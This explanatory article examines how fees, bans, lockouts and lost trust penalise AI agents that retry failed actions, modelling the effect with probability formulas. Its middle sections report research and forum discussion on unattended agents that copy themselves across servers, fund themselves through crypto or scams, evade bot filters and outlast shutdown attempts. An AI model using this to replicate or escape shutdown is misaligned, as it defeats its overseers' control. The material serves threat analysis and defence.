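# How real-world systems punish repeated attempts by AI agents

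## What changes when an AI agent leaves the sandbox

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a browser, a command line, an email account or a wallet. Agents often fail, and they usually try again. In a sandbox, a closed environment where developers train or test agents, a failed attempt has almost no consequences. Outside the sandbox, it can lead to a waiting period, a charge, a closed account, a permanent loss of money or a person who stops answering. People disagree about how much these penalties would hold back an agent that no human looks after. The answer matters for everyday products, such as a shopping assistant that has to get through a checkout page, and for the worry in AI safety that an agent might some day keep itself running without anyone's permission.

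### Agents with and without a person behind them

Lassiter and Bent (2026) complain in *Defining AI Agents* that the word "agent" has no standard definition. OpenAI speaks of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own steps and tool use. A mechanical description is enough to understand failed attempts. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules on agents, describes an agent as a large language model paired with tools that either gather information (reading an email) or cause side effects (making a bank transfer). A control program called the harness gives the model its task and the history of its actions so far. The model names the next tool call, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the history, and the cycle repeats until the model decides that the task is complete.

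Retrying follows from this loop. A failed call comes back as more text, and the model must choose what to do next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) even uses the loop to decide whether a system counts as an agent, because the loop lets the system try different strategies and adapt to the outcomes.

A retry is another attempt at the same goal after a failure, whether by the same method or a different one. If an agent fails to submit a shop's online form, pressing "submit" again is a retry, and so is emailing the shop instead. The shop's server will log the second press but won't record that the email is part of the same effort, so a count of retries based on the server's logs would miss the email.

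Most agents have a person supporting them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to operate without user involvement, and ranks five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. At the middle level, the agent plans and acts on its own but asks the user when it needs something only the user has, such as sign-in credentials. An unattended agent has no human to ask, and none to check its actions, repair its failures or pay its bills.

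Being unattended is a stricter condition than being unsupervised. Commercial assistants such as Muse and Gemini Spark may work for hours without anyone looking, but each has a customer with a bank card, a phone number and the ability to call a help desk. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that when users stop watching each step, checking moves into the surrounding software and organisation, through permissions, logs, checkpoints and recovery. An unattended agent has no one to handle the recovery.

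### What free retries are worth

Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, and that the attempts are independent. All $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Researchers who test agents use pass@k to mean the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) summarises it as the question "Can retries rescue the task?" Often they can. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 14% chance of at least one success in 3 attempts, about an even chance in 14, and a 99% chance in 100. So an agent that is nearly useless with one try becomes nearly dependable with a hundred, provided that something in the loop can recognise a success.

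The formula can overestimate an agent's chance of success. It assumes that $p$ is above zero, but if the agent cannot do a task, more attempts don't help. It also gives too high a figure when $p$ is an average across tasks of differing difficulty. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Using that average gives a 73% chance of success within three attempts, but calculating the two groups separately gives 61%, because most of the retries go to the hard tasks. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is questionable. An agent that carries a wrong assumption from one attempt to the next will do worse than the formula predicts, and one that learns from error messages may do better.

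Milletarì and Kundu compare pass@k with a stricter measure, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, which is $p^k$ for a single task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99.9% chance of completing a task at least once in three tries, but only a 35% chance of completing ten such tasks without a failure. The first figure is a fair guide to what the agent can achieve if failures leave no trace, but the second starts to matter if each failure goes on a record attached to the agent's account.

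Even in a sandbox, retrying takes time and compute, which can be substantial for long tasks. A penalty is any loss a failed attempt causes beyond that time and compute.

### What the sandbox supplies

In a sandbox, an agent gets resets and as many attempts as the tester allows. The environment keeps no record of its earlier failures, and those failures harm no one. In the open world, the agent partly loses each of these advantages, some more than others.

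Outside the sandbox, an operator can only partly reset what an agent has done. *L3M* (2026), a design for a harness (the software that runs an agent), lets an operator rewind an agent to an earlier turn and restore the files it has changed since then, but a web request that has already left the machine cannot be undone. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes the same point more generally by distinguishing an agent's context from the state of the world. The harness can always cut the context, the running text of what the agent has seen and concluded, back to an earlier point, but the agent can restore the state of the world only sometimes. *WebOperator* (2025), in discussing software that explores the web by backtracking, notes that an action that changes lasting data on a website may be impossible to reverse.

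Outside the sandbox, the tester no longer controls how many attempts an agent gets. Whoever runs the login page, payment system or inbox sets the limit, and may not disclose it in advance.

The biggest change is that failures stay on record. After a sandbox reset, nothing in the environment shows that the agent ever failed. Outside the sandbox, companies and people keep records under whatever identifies the agent to them, which may be an account, key, card, phone number, address or name. Cutting back the agent's context erases its own memory of a failure, but not a bank's record of it. If someone rewinds the agent, it may repeat its last mistake after the bank has already counted two failures.

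In a sandbox, the customers are simulated and the money is pretend, but outside it an agent can harm real people. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The passenger's only connection to the agent is a shared booking system, but they can complain, dispute the change or demand that someone switch the agent off.

Agents can still repeat much of what they do with almost no penalty. Reading a public page twice rarely hurts anyone, and an agent can draft a letter forty times on its own machine before sending it. Penalties apply to attempts that other people or their systems see. An agent that practices in private can keep others from seeing many of its failures, but it can't test how a landlord or a bank's fraud checks will respond without dealing with the real ones.

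### Five kinds of penalty

The penalties differ in what the agent has to give up before it can try again.

| Penalty | Everyday example | What another attempt needs |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A phone refuses further fingerprints for half a minute after several bad readings | Time |
| Fee | A traveller books the wrong day, and the airline charges for the cancellation | Some money |
| Loss of identity | A website locks an account after too many wrong passwords | Recovery of the account, or another identity |
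| Loss of funds | Someone sends a payment to the wrong person and it settles | New money |
| Loss of a person's trust | A landlord gets a muddled email from a stranger and deletes the next one unread | A repaired relationship, or a different landlord |

As failures accumulate, the penalty can change from a delay to the loss of a login method. NIST, the US standards agency, requires fingerprint and face readers used for logins to impose a delay of at least 30 seconds after a short run of failures and to switch off after a longer one. The user must then log in another way.

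Delays are the mildest of the five penalties for an AI agent because software doesn't get bored, but an agent that rents its computer by the hour pays for the wait. Fees are predictable. Lost trust is the hardest penalty to plan for. A landlord, for example, doesn't publish how many bad emails it takes to lose their trust, and may tell other landlords about the agent.

### Repairable and terminal failures

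Some failures leave the agent poorer or slower but still able to continue. Others end the matter. Zhai and colleagues sort agents' actions into four classes that help in telling these apart:

- Idempotent actions, in their usage, leave the world unchanged, like reading a file or fetching a web page.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An agent that creates a file can delete it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further step can bring things to an acceptable state: a correction after a mistaken email, a cancellation with a fee.
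- Irreversible actions have no remedy, or none at a bearable price. A settled payment is one example, and deleting the only copy of some data is another.

Zhai and colleagues were studying users who change the instructions halfway through a task, but their classes also apply to retries. They also define a reversibility ratio, the share of the tools available for a task that fall into the first two classes. An agent that can read pages, create files, book tickets and settle payments has a ratio of one half. In a sandbox with a full reset, the ratio is in effect 1, whatever the tools, because the tester can undo everything. Zhai and colleagues stress that a more capable model does not change the ratio. Better planning may prevent a mistaken payment but cannot reverse one that has settled.

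A terminal failure is one after which an agent can't try again with the same identity or funds. Whether a failure is terminal depends on what the agent has in reserve and whether anyone will help, not just on whether the action is reversible. An agent with $500 that loses $5 to a wrong address has done something irreversible, but it can carry on. If the $5 was all it had, the failure is terminal. A reversible failure can also be terminal. NIST's rules allow the holder of a disabled login key to attach it to the account again, so the lockout is a nuisance for a person who can prove who they are. The same lockout may be final for an unattended agent that has no second way to prove its identity.

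Whether an agent can recover from a mistake changes what counts as good performance. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) fails an entire run for one bad choice of tool when a wrong call cannot be undone. When the agent can recover, it may still pass by eventually choosing well, as long as it does nothing unsafe along the way. The risk of losing an account also limits the free-retry formula, since an agent cannot count on a hundred attempts if its account might be closed after the third failure.

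### Defences built against thieves and spammers

Some of these penalties, such as cancellation fees and bad first impressions, are older than computers. But most of the automated ones exist because of criminals. NIST caps failed logins to protect against "online guessing attacks", and the free-retry formula shows why a defender needs the cap. A random guess at a six-digit code has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so an attacker with unlimited tries eventually gets in. NIST permits at most 100 failed tries in a row, which limits the attacker's chance to about one in 10,000.

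*Automated Threats to Web Applications*, a catalogue from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, lists other attacks that website owners defend against. They include trying different usernames and passwords until a pair works, running many small payment authorisations to find out which stolen cards are still good, guessing a stolen card's missing expiry date or security code, opening accounts in bulk for later misuse, and posting spam. OWASP stresses that most of these attacks abuse functions that work as intended. The thief uses the ordinary login form and checkout page, so site owners have to detect the attack by its repetition.

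This is a problem for an agent with harmless aims, because an unreliable agent also relies on repeated attempts to get things done. Suppose an agent is buying printer paper with its owner's card and can't tell which format the page requires for the expiry date. It tries the month first, then the year first, then a four-digit year. The merchant's logs show one card number with three different expiry dates within a few seconds, and a fraud filter built to catch people guessing expiry dates will probably flag the attempts.

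Filters of this kind judge visitors by behaviour because they can measure it. Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for websites, sells its bot defences as protection against software that copies content, tries stolen passwords in login forms and hoards stock. According to Cloudflare's *Bot detection engines*, the system compares requests with a database of known malicious fingerprints. It also applies machine learning to technical details of the request, the session and the browser, and produces a score from 1 to 99 for how likely the visitor is to be human. An optional feature detects departures from a site's normal traffic. None of these inputs measures purpose, so a well-behaved agent can still get a low score because it is automated. The website's owner chooses what to do with visitors who score low.

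Visa (2025) lists bot detection systems that "can mistakenly block legitimate agentic transactions" among merchants' difficulties. Writing for Cloudflare, Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that websites have long classified agents' traffic by network address and by the name the software gives for itself. Both are easy to fake, so defences sometimes target the wrong visitor. Both companies were promoting a scheme for registering approved agents and had a commercial reason to emphasise this problem, but the problem does follow from how the filters work. Security specialists are still catching up. Version 1.3 of OWASP's handbook of automated threats, released in March 2026, lists the same twenty-one threats as before, and that June Zaw (2026), one of the project's leaders, was asking colleagues to help work out how traffic from AI agents affects websites.

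## Three views on whether these penalties would stop an unattended agent

Security filters often catch harmless agents, but people disagree about whether they would stop an unattended one. Some people think the penalties are a real barrier, because an agent on its own can't get the accounts and money it needs to continue. Others think the penalties make repeated attempts more expensive, an expense that spammers and fraudsters have met for decades and that an agent could meet too. Still others describe the penalties as a policy, because site owners, banks and AI companies choose how harshly to treat automated visitors and can change that choice. Few writers on the subject hold only one of these views.

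### The barrier view

Online services are usually designed for people who can sign up with a phone, a bank card and a name. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent had a fixed monthly budget and counted as dead if it ran out. The researchers built the agents on OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, and removed or inverted its default clause against self-preservation, which encouraged the agents to keep themselves going. Humans still had to create accounts for them and repair their failures. Masumori and colleagues blame the lack of an "agent-native environment" online, writing that "an agent cannot, on its own, obtain an identity, a wallet, or standing".

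The wallet is the most debatable item on that list. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, agrees that a software agent can't become a counterparty in traditional finance without account opening, "know your customer" (KYC) identity checks, money-laundering screening and a decision about who is liable for it. But in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain do some of the work of banks, software can already control a wallet and trade with it. An agent can therefore create its own wallet, in the sense of a cryptographic key that controls funds, though it still has to find funds to put there.

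The other half of the barrier argument concerns money. Several people made it in reply to *Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, 2026), a March post on the forum LessWrong warning that agents may start copying themselves from server to server. One commenter, who was running an OpenClaw agent for research, pointed out that an effective agent needs one of the best models, which are expensive. Such an agent might steal cryptocurrency and buy model access from a shady reseller, but the commenter doubted that this market had room for many agents.

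Exclusion can leave an agent unable to cover its costs. Suppose an agent spends $40 a day on a capable model and earns $60 a day through a freelance marketplace. If the marketplace closes its account and it can find only $15 of work a day elsewhere, it loses $25 a day. With $500 in savings, it could keep paying for its computing for 20 days. It could switch to a cheaper model, but that model might not be able to do the work.

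Another commenter doubted that agents would get as far as earning anything. Almost none of the agents this person had used could pass reCAPTCHA v2, a common test for telling people from software, without help. Agents would also have trouble registering with cloud services and getting access keys. The commenter expected them to fail at these steps many times before any got through, which would give defenders plenty of failures to study. A third commenter argued that anyone can trace a crypto token, even if nobody can shut it down, and that an agent would find it very hard to launder money well enough to hide its trail.

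Some test evidence supports the barrier view. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Black and colleagues of whether models could copy themselves onto outside infrastructure. The models managed many of the component tasks, such as renting cloud servers and writing self-spreading programs. They could not complete the whole sequence, and they had particular trouble with identity verification. But Black and colleagues published the tests in April 2025, so the results are weak evidence about what models can do at the end of 2026.

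The argument from cost is also weaker now. The commenter who thought good models were too expensive expected this to change in six to nine months, once freely downloadable models matched the best ones of early 2026. That period is about over, and the best downloadable models are only some months behind the leaders. The commenter was also reassured that commercial models often ask permission before acting, but this habit is unrelated to penalties, and someone running a downloaded model could train it away. The argument from identity has held up better. A more capable model may be better at filling in forms, but it still has no passport or credit history. Even that obstacle could be removed, since Masumori and colleagues say humans are standing in "for now" for an environment that doesn't exist yet.

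### The price view

Spammers fail nearly all the time. Most recipients delete the message and mail providers close the accounts, but spammers open new ones because the occasional success pays for the failures. *Proof-of-Agentness (2026)*, a proposal for checking whether a website visitor is an AI agent or a simple script, compares such checks to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep software out. Abusers solve CAPTCHAs by hand or pay a service to do it. An extra check is therefore useful in practice only if the cost it adds changes the economics of large-scale abuse.

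eggsyntax applies similar reasoning to agents that copy themselves. Much of the earlier worry about self-replicating AI concerned a model stealing its own weights, the trained numbers that make it work. A large model's weights fill about a terabyte, and AI companies guard them. An OpenClaw agent doesn't need to take them anywhere. The model stays with the company that sells access to it, the harness is a free download, and the only part peculiar to the agent is a handful of text files of about 50 KB that set out its character and aims. To copy itself, the agent gets space on a server, uploads these files, installs the harness and starts it. Some hosting companies offer free tiers that would do for a start.

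The copy will eventually need money. eggsyntax lists gig work, prediction markets, new crypto tokens, donations and scams as possible sources, and says that many agents' attempts to fund themselves fail. If a copy does establish itself with no human in control, people could try to shut it down by four main routes:

- The hosting company can switch off the server. This works well if the agent uses an ordinary host and is visible on the open web, and less well if it hides or runs on a distributed system.
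- AI companies can refuse to serve it. The agent can answer by changing models, or by splitting its requests into pieces that look innocent.
- Financial firms can cut off its funds. Cancelling a credit card is fairly easy, but an agent may be able to move between crypto tokens faster than anyone can shut them down.
- Someone can find a security flaw in the harness and use it to disable the agents that run on it, provided that the developers haven't patched the flaw first.

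eggsyntax puts the overall difficulty anywhere from "simple" to "very difficult". The hardest case is an agent that runs an open-source model on a host with no central operator. A successful shutdown may not last, either. In 2021 police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop Emotet, a piece of malware, and within a year it was spreading again.

The post is more a worry about the near future than a report of something that has happened. The decentralised host that prompted it was probably a crypto scam, by eggsyntax's own guess. In the comments, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm from self-copying agents in 2026 below 20%, partly because so few companies sold models good enough to run one, and those companies could intervene.

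Copying also changes what a ban means. One commenter compared a parent agent that gives a single copy one ether, a unit of cryptocurrency, with a parent that gives a hundredth of an ether to each of 100 copies. By the commenter's figures, the single copy could buy about 500 million tokens (fragments of text) of model use and each of the hundred about 5 million, which the commenter thought would probably be enough. If a thief empties one wallet, the other 99 copies carry on. Suppose that each copy has a 2% chance of finding a way to support itself. With 100 independent copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is

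$$1-(1-0.02)^{100}\approx 87\%$$

The free-retry formula applies here too, except that the attempts happen in parallel and any one copy can fail permanently without ending the effort. The commenter's reasoning holds only if the copies are independent, so that a trick that empties one wallet doesn't work on the others. But copies share a model and a set of habits. Allen and colleagues observe that even different AI models tend to fail in similar ways, so a filter that catches one copy may well catch them all.

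Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the price view its most formal statement. They define a self-sovereign agent as one that pays for its own operation and needs no continuing human involvement, and they describe how it might sustain itself. The earning loop begins with the agent selling its work and keeping the proceeds in a crypto wallet, from which it pays for models and servers. Some sellers of both already accept cryptocurrency. The agent can fund itself if its expected revenue $R$ over some period covers its costs:

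$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{run}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

Here $C_{\text{run}}$ combines four costs that Qu and colleagues list separately: running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and paying transaction fees. $C_{\text{retry}}$ is the cost of failing and trying again. Treating retries as another cost is the price view. Qu and colleagues give wasted model and API calls as examples of this cost, which an agent would also pay in a sandbox. Losing an account and all the revenue it would have brought in could cost far more.

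Money doesn't make the agent safe, because a host can switch off a rich agent as easily as a poor one. Qu and colleagues therefore add a replication loop, in which the agent spends its surplus on new servers and starts copies of itself there. The lineage persists if it brings new copies online faster than others take them down:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

If each copy starts a new one every ten days on average and lasts twenty days before a takedown, the population will tend to grow. If copies last only five days, it will die out. Even with twenty-day lifetimes, a lineage that begins with one copy dies out half the time in the simplest random model, where copies start and stop independently at constant rates. Starting with ten copies cuts that risk to about one in a thousand. Defenders therefore have their best chance early, and eggsyntax also recommends acting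 before such agents have spread far.

In another loop, the agent tracks its profits, failures and bans, tests changes to its own methods, and reverses any that make things worse.

Qu and colleagues admit that no fully self-sovereign agent existed when they wrote in April 2026. They cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of the work to standard, though newer models may have since done better. They argue that it would be enough for an agent to be profitable at one narrow task, or only some of the time. One of their examples is an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. The $200 was revenue before costs, and it came through a platform that could have closed the account.

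Some people expect cloud companies and governments to keep such agents out. Qu and colleagues answer that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". This still allows for penalties that keep self-supporting agents rare, which might satisfy a bank but not someone who fears that even one could do great damage.

It is harder to tell where Allen and colleagues stand. Their June 2026 survey, edited by two researchers at the cryptocurrency research initiative IC3, covers how crypto and AI can help each other. It introduces the term "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. Someone might release one on purpose, or a customer service agent might escape its sandbox and copy itself. An ordinary platform can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, but on a blockchain nobody can do either. The agent can't reverse its own payments either, so it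 can't recover money it sends to the wrong address.

Parts of the survey also support the barrier view. Agents' crypto payments mostly use stablecoins, tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar, and the main issuers can freeze them and sometimes do. Allen and colleagues say a wallet lets an agent pay without asking a human each time, which they call automation. They reject the popular claim that a wallet makes the agent autonomous, because whoever runs its servers can still turn them off.

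### The policy view

Both the barrier and the price depend on people's decisions. Hosts decide how much to ask of new customers and how quickly to act on complaints, which helps set both rates in Qu and colleagues' replication condition. Website owners make a similar choice about suspected bots. Stricter and more frequent checks make abuse more expensive, but *Proof-of-Agentness* points out that they also burden ordinary agents. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Tourpe (2026) argues more broadly that outcomes will depend as much on institutional design and governance as on technology.

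The most active holders of this view want "Know Your Agent" checks, which would establish which agent is acting and who authorised it. At a conference in September 2026, Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, called this the next compliance challenge for financial firms (Gordon 2026, *'Know your agent'*). Ayers (2026), in *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, urges governments, companies and standards bodies to act now. Ayers runs Socure, an identity-checking company that stands to gain if they do.

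*PYMNTS's The KYA Moment* explains that agents run continuously and "retry efficiently", which is how fraud systems expect criminals to behave. Supporters argue that verified identity would let a merchant treat the two differently. A verified agent having trouble entering its owner's card expiry date might get a few more tries, while an unknown visitor doing the same thing would get none. Gong's "bounded autonomy" similarly aims to widen the range of actions that people can safely delegate to agents while keeping someone accountable for them. An unattended agent has no one to vouch for it, so rules that help other agents could leave it worse off.

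*Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* makes a stronger prediction, that platforms will switch to gates that verify that a human is present, which agents cannot pass. Platforms have long relied on friction, small nuisances that make automation tedious, but agents can automate their way through those. If the prediction is right, policy could again stop agents instead of only slowing them down. An agent could still get around such a gate by finding a human to go through it, and eggsyntax expects that some people would help, whether for money, because an agent persuaded them, or out of misguided ideology.

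Writers who fear that agents could withstand these penalties also want people to add obstacles. eggsyntax asks hosting companies to watch for servers that call AI models unusually often, AI companies to work out how to recognise and block such agents, and financial firms to consider when to demand stricter know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring for odd patterns of automated server purchases and adding economic friction for fully automated participants.

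The main weakness of the policy view is that nobody controls all the settings. In September 2026 Visa, Mastercard and Ant International launched a shared Know Your Agent framework, but according to *The Straits Times' Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework (2026)*, card networks and digital wallets keep their own risk controls. An agent that one host rejects can try another with looser rules. Partial defences might also do harm. One commenter on eggsyntax's post compared them to stopping a course of antibiotics too early, because if defenders remove most but not all of the self-copying agents, the survivors will be the ones best at getting past the defences. Another commenter preferred weak defences at first, so that early and fairly harmless agents would alarm the public. Someone replied that the alarm would lose its force if people learned that defenders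 had held back on purpose.

### Questions that divide the three views

Five questions separate the holders of these views, and most of them are open to evidence.

- What does a failure cost? If failures mostly bring delays and small fees, an agent can budget for them. If one mistake can take its only account or all its money, an average cost per retry tells us little about whether it will survive.
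- Can a banned agent return under a new identity? *Tempting the Agent (2026)* asks when reputation alone can discipline an agent whose controller can abandon one identity and create another with little consequence. The answer may depend on the kind of identity. A commenter who works on agent identity noted that anyone can create 99 wallet addresses in 30 seconds, but nobody can fake an address that has existed for two years.
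- Do agents know when to stop? Spammers give up on a method that no longer pays. The price view assumes that an agent would do the same, and wouldn't spend its last dollars on a form that it will never get through.
- How have agents fared in practice? The OpenLife agents had human help and brought in some outside income. Whether agents can cover their costs without such help matters more to the barrier view than any test of a single skill.
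- Which way are access rules moving? Websites and banks could close their doors to agents in general, or they could open them to registered agents and leave the rest outside.

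## How a penalty changes the arithmetic of trying again

The free-retry formula assumes that a failed attempt never prevents the next one. To drop that assumption, we add the ban risk $q$, the chance that a single failure ends the agent's use of its current identity. The numbers in the model below are illustrative. Real ban risks differ from site to site, and an agent usually can't look them up.

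### Succeeding before a ban

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that after each failure the site bans the agent with probability $q$. Let $S$ be the chance that the agent succeeds before the site bans it. The agent may succeed at once, with probability $p$. Otherwise it may fail but escape a ban, with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$, which puts it back where it started with the same chance $S$. So

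$$S = p + (1-p)(1-q)\,S$$

and solving for $S$ gives

$$S = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}$$

With $p$ = 5% and no ban risk, $S$ is 100%, because the agent can keep trying until it succeeds. If each failure carries a 5% risk of a ban ($q$ = 5%), $S$ falls to 51%, so a site can stop about half of such agents while leaving 19 out of 20 failures unpunished. At $q$ = 20%, $S$ falls to 21%.

The formula is easier to see through when written as odds:

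$$\frac{S}{1-S} = \frac{1}{q}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An attempt with a 5% chance of success has odds of 1 to 19. Retrying until the agent succeeds or is banned multiplies those odds by $1/q$, where $q$ is the chance that a failure brings a ban. The multiplier is 20 when $q$ is 5% and 5 when $q$ is 20%. If every failure brings a ban, the agent gets one try, so the multiplier is 1.

### What the first success costs

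So far a ban has ended the story. If the agent can replace a banned identity, the question becomes how much it pays before it first succeeds. Let each attempt cost $c$ and each identity cost $I$. On average the agent needs $1/p$ attempts, of which $(1-p)/p$ fail, and a share $q$ of those failures brings a ban. It pays for the identity it starts with and for one more after every ban:

$$\text{average cost} = \frac{c}{p} + I\left(1+\frac{(1-p)q}{p}\right)$$

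Consider an agent that pays $0.10 per attempt, with a 5% chance of success on each attempt and a 20% risk of a ban after each failure. On average, it needs 20 attempts and 4.8 identities to succeed once. The attempts cost $2, so the average total is $26 if each identity costs $5 and $962 if each costs $200.

When identities are expensive, an attempt's chance of success matters much more than its price. Suppose that a better model doubles the success chance to 10% but costs ten times as much to run. With $200 identities, switching to it lowers the average cost of a success from $962 to $570. In a sandbox, the same switch would waste money, raising the average cost from $2 to $10.

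Results also vary widely around the average. An agent that can afford exactly four identities still has a 39% chance of losing all four without a success. The formula also assumes that another identity is always for sale. People who hold the price view and people who hold the barrier view can both accept this arithmetic and still disagree about $I$. On the barrier view, an unattended agent often can't buy a replacement at any price.

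An account may also be worth protecting for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose it brings in other work worth $200. One more attempt by the same agent has a 5% chance of success and a 19% chance of losing the account, which is an expected loss of $38. The attempt is worth making only if success would bring in more than about $762. An agent that weighs the task's value against only the $0.10 price of an attempt will try far too often.

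### Weak agents, strong agents and tasks with several steps

Much paid work takes several steps on one account. A freelancer registers, confirms an address, lists a service, delivers the work and withdraws the payment, and a ban at any point ends the job. If all five steps have the same $p$ and $q$, the chance of completing them all on one identity is $S^5$. The table gives illustrative results for a weak agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts and a strong one that succeeds on 80%.

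| Ban risk per failure | Weak agent, one step | Weak agent, five steps | Strong agent, one step | Strong agent, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 51% | 3.5% | 99% | 94% |
| 20% | 21% | 0.04% | 95% | 78% |
| 100% | 5% | under 0.0001% | 80% | 33% |

Without bans, the weak agent eventually completes all five steps, as the strong one does, but it needs about 100 attempts instead of about six. A 5% ban risk puts their success rates 90 percentage points apart. The weak agent then succeeds only 3.5% of the time, while the strong agent succeeds 78% of the time even when its ban risk is 20%.

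Sandbox tests show that repeated attempts help a weaker model catch up with a stronger one. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the code the agent had left after the previous one. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model, completed 51% of the chains in one attempt, against 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Given eight attempts at each chain, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 77.5% at least once, more than Opus 5.5 completed in one attempt. Opus 5.5 reached 84% with eight attempts, so the gap shrank from 16 points to about 6.

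The weaker model had two kinds of help there. Every attempt started from a clean copy of the project, and hidden tests identified the attempt that had worked. Agents are poor at identifying it themselves. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time. Practising in private therefore only partly protects an agent from penalties, because it may write many drafts and still submit a bad one.

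*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, has a striking example of how the scoring rule can change which agent looks best. In one of its settings, three models each tried 25 tasks eight times:

| Model | Tasks completed at least once in eight attempts | Tasks completed in all eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 20 | 1 |
| Gemini | 19 | 0 |
| Opus | 17 | 6 |

Someone who can discard failed attempts would choose Grok, but Opus looks much safer if failures lead to lost accounts. With 25 tasks, the three-task difference in the middle column could easily be chance, though the difference in the last column is harder to explain that way.

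Some failures go unnoticed at first. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied code that passes a weak set of tests but contains bugs that a thorough set would catch. They let models generate up to 200 solutions to each problem, accepted the first that passed the weak tests, and scored it +1 if it was correct. If it was buggy, they subtracted a penalty, which they varied from 0 to 8. When bugs were penalized, the best number of tries was often five or fewer, even if computing was free, and sometimes it was zero. Problems that take many tries tend to be hard ones, where the solution that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. The models are old now, but the logic still holds for any agent whose only evidence of success is a lack of complaints so far.

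### How small failures add up

A strong agent is also likely to fail at least once if the job is long enough. Cuadron and Gupta's agents completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time. If 5% of requests fail independently, the chance of completing 20 without a failure is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, close to the measured 39%.

Retries help with this, up to a point. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives the chance of finishing $k$ steps when each attempt succeeds with probability $\delta$ and the agent may make $r$ attempts at each step:

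$$\left[1-(1-\delta)^r\right]^k$$

If the agent has a fixed total of $B$ attempts, $r$ is $B/k$, so a longer job leaves fewer attempts for each step. With 20 attempts and $\delta$ = 50%, the formula gives a 72% chance of finishing five steps but only a 6% chance of finishing ten. These figures assume that the agent splits its attempts equally in advance, so they are too low for an agent that carries unused attempts forward. Such an agent finishes five steps 99% of the time and ten steps 59% of the time. The longer job is still much riskier, and carrying attempts forward doesn't help if the site, rather than the agent's own budget, sets the limit, for example by allowing four tries at each page.

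### Delay and runway

A waiting period uses up part of an unattended agent's runway, the time it can keep paying for its computing before its money runs out. Suppose that the agent has $600 and spends $15 a day, which gives it 40 days, and that a site allows three attempts a day. It can then make 120 attempts. At a 1% success chance per attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.99^{120}\approx 70\%$$

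If the site allows only one attempt a day, the figure falls to 33%. A wait that doubles after each failure lowers it further. If the first wait is one minute, the sixteenth would end on day 46. That leaves the agent 16 attempts and a 15% chance, even though the site has closed no account and charged no fee.

Delays and bans can also act together. With at most $n$ attempts before the money runs out, the chance of success is

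$$S_n = S\left[1-\big((1-p)(1-q)\big)^n\right]$$

Adding a 1% ban risk per attempt to the example with 120 attempts cuts the chance of success from 70% to 46%. Using extra money to double the runway to 80 days would raise the chance from 70% to 91% without bans, but only from 46% to 50% with them. An agent in this position should spend extra money on a better model, if one is available, before buying more time.

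Mathematicians have studied a more general version of this problem. In a multi-armed bandit, a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance trying new machines against playing the best one so far. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, 2022) adds a rule that the game stops if the player's total falls below a set threshold. The paper separates losses from choosing badly while still in the game from losses due to ruin, and proves a lower bound on the chance of ruin under any strategy. No strategy is best for every set of machines, because past a certain point doing better on one set means doing worse on another. An agent that needs income and doesn't yet know which jobs pay is in roughly this situation, except that it must also pay rent while it decides.

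### Attempts that share a blind spot

The model treats attempts as independent, as the free-retry formula does. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that a hidden condition shared between attempts, such as the same prompt, can lower the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries but never raise it.

Repeated attempts can succeed much less often than they would if each attempt were independent. Cuadron and Gupta's agents completed 51% of chains on average in a single attempt. At that rate, at least one of eight independent attempts would almost always succeed, but the agents completed only 71% of chains at least once in eight attempts. The same chains also tend to be hard for different models. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 16% of chains, and none completed another 16%. If the models' results were independent, each group would be expected to contain fewer than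 one chain. So an agent that switches models after a failure may gain less new information than expected.

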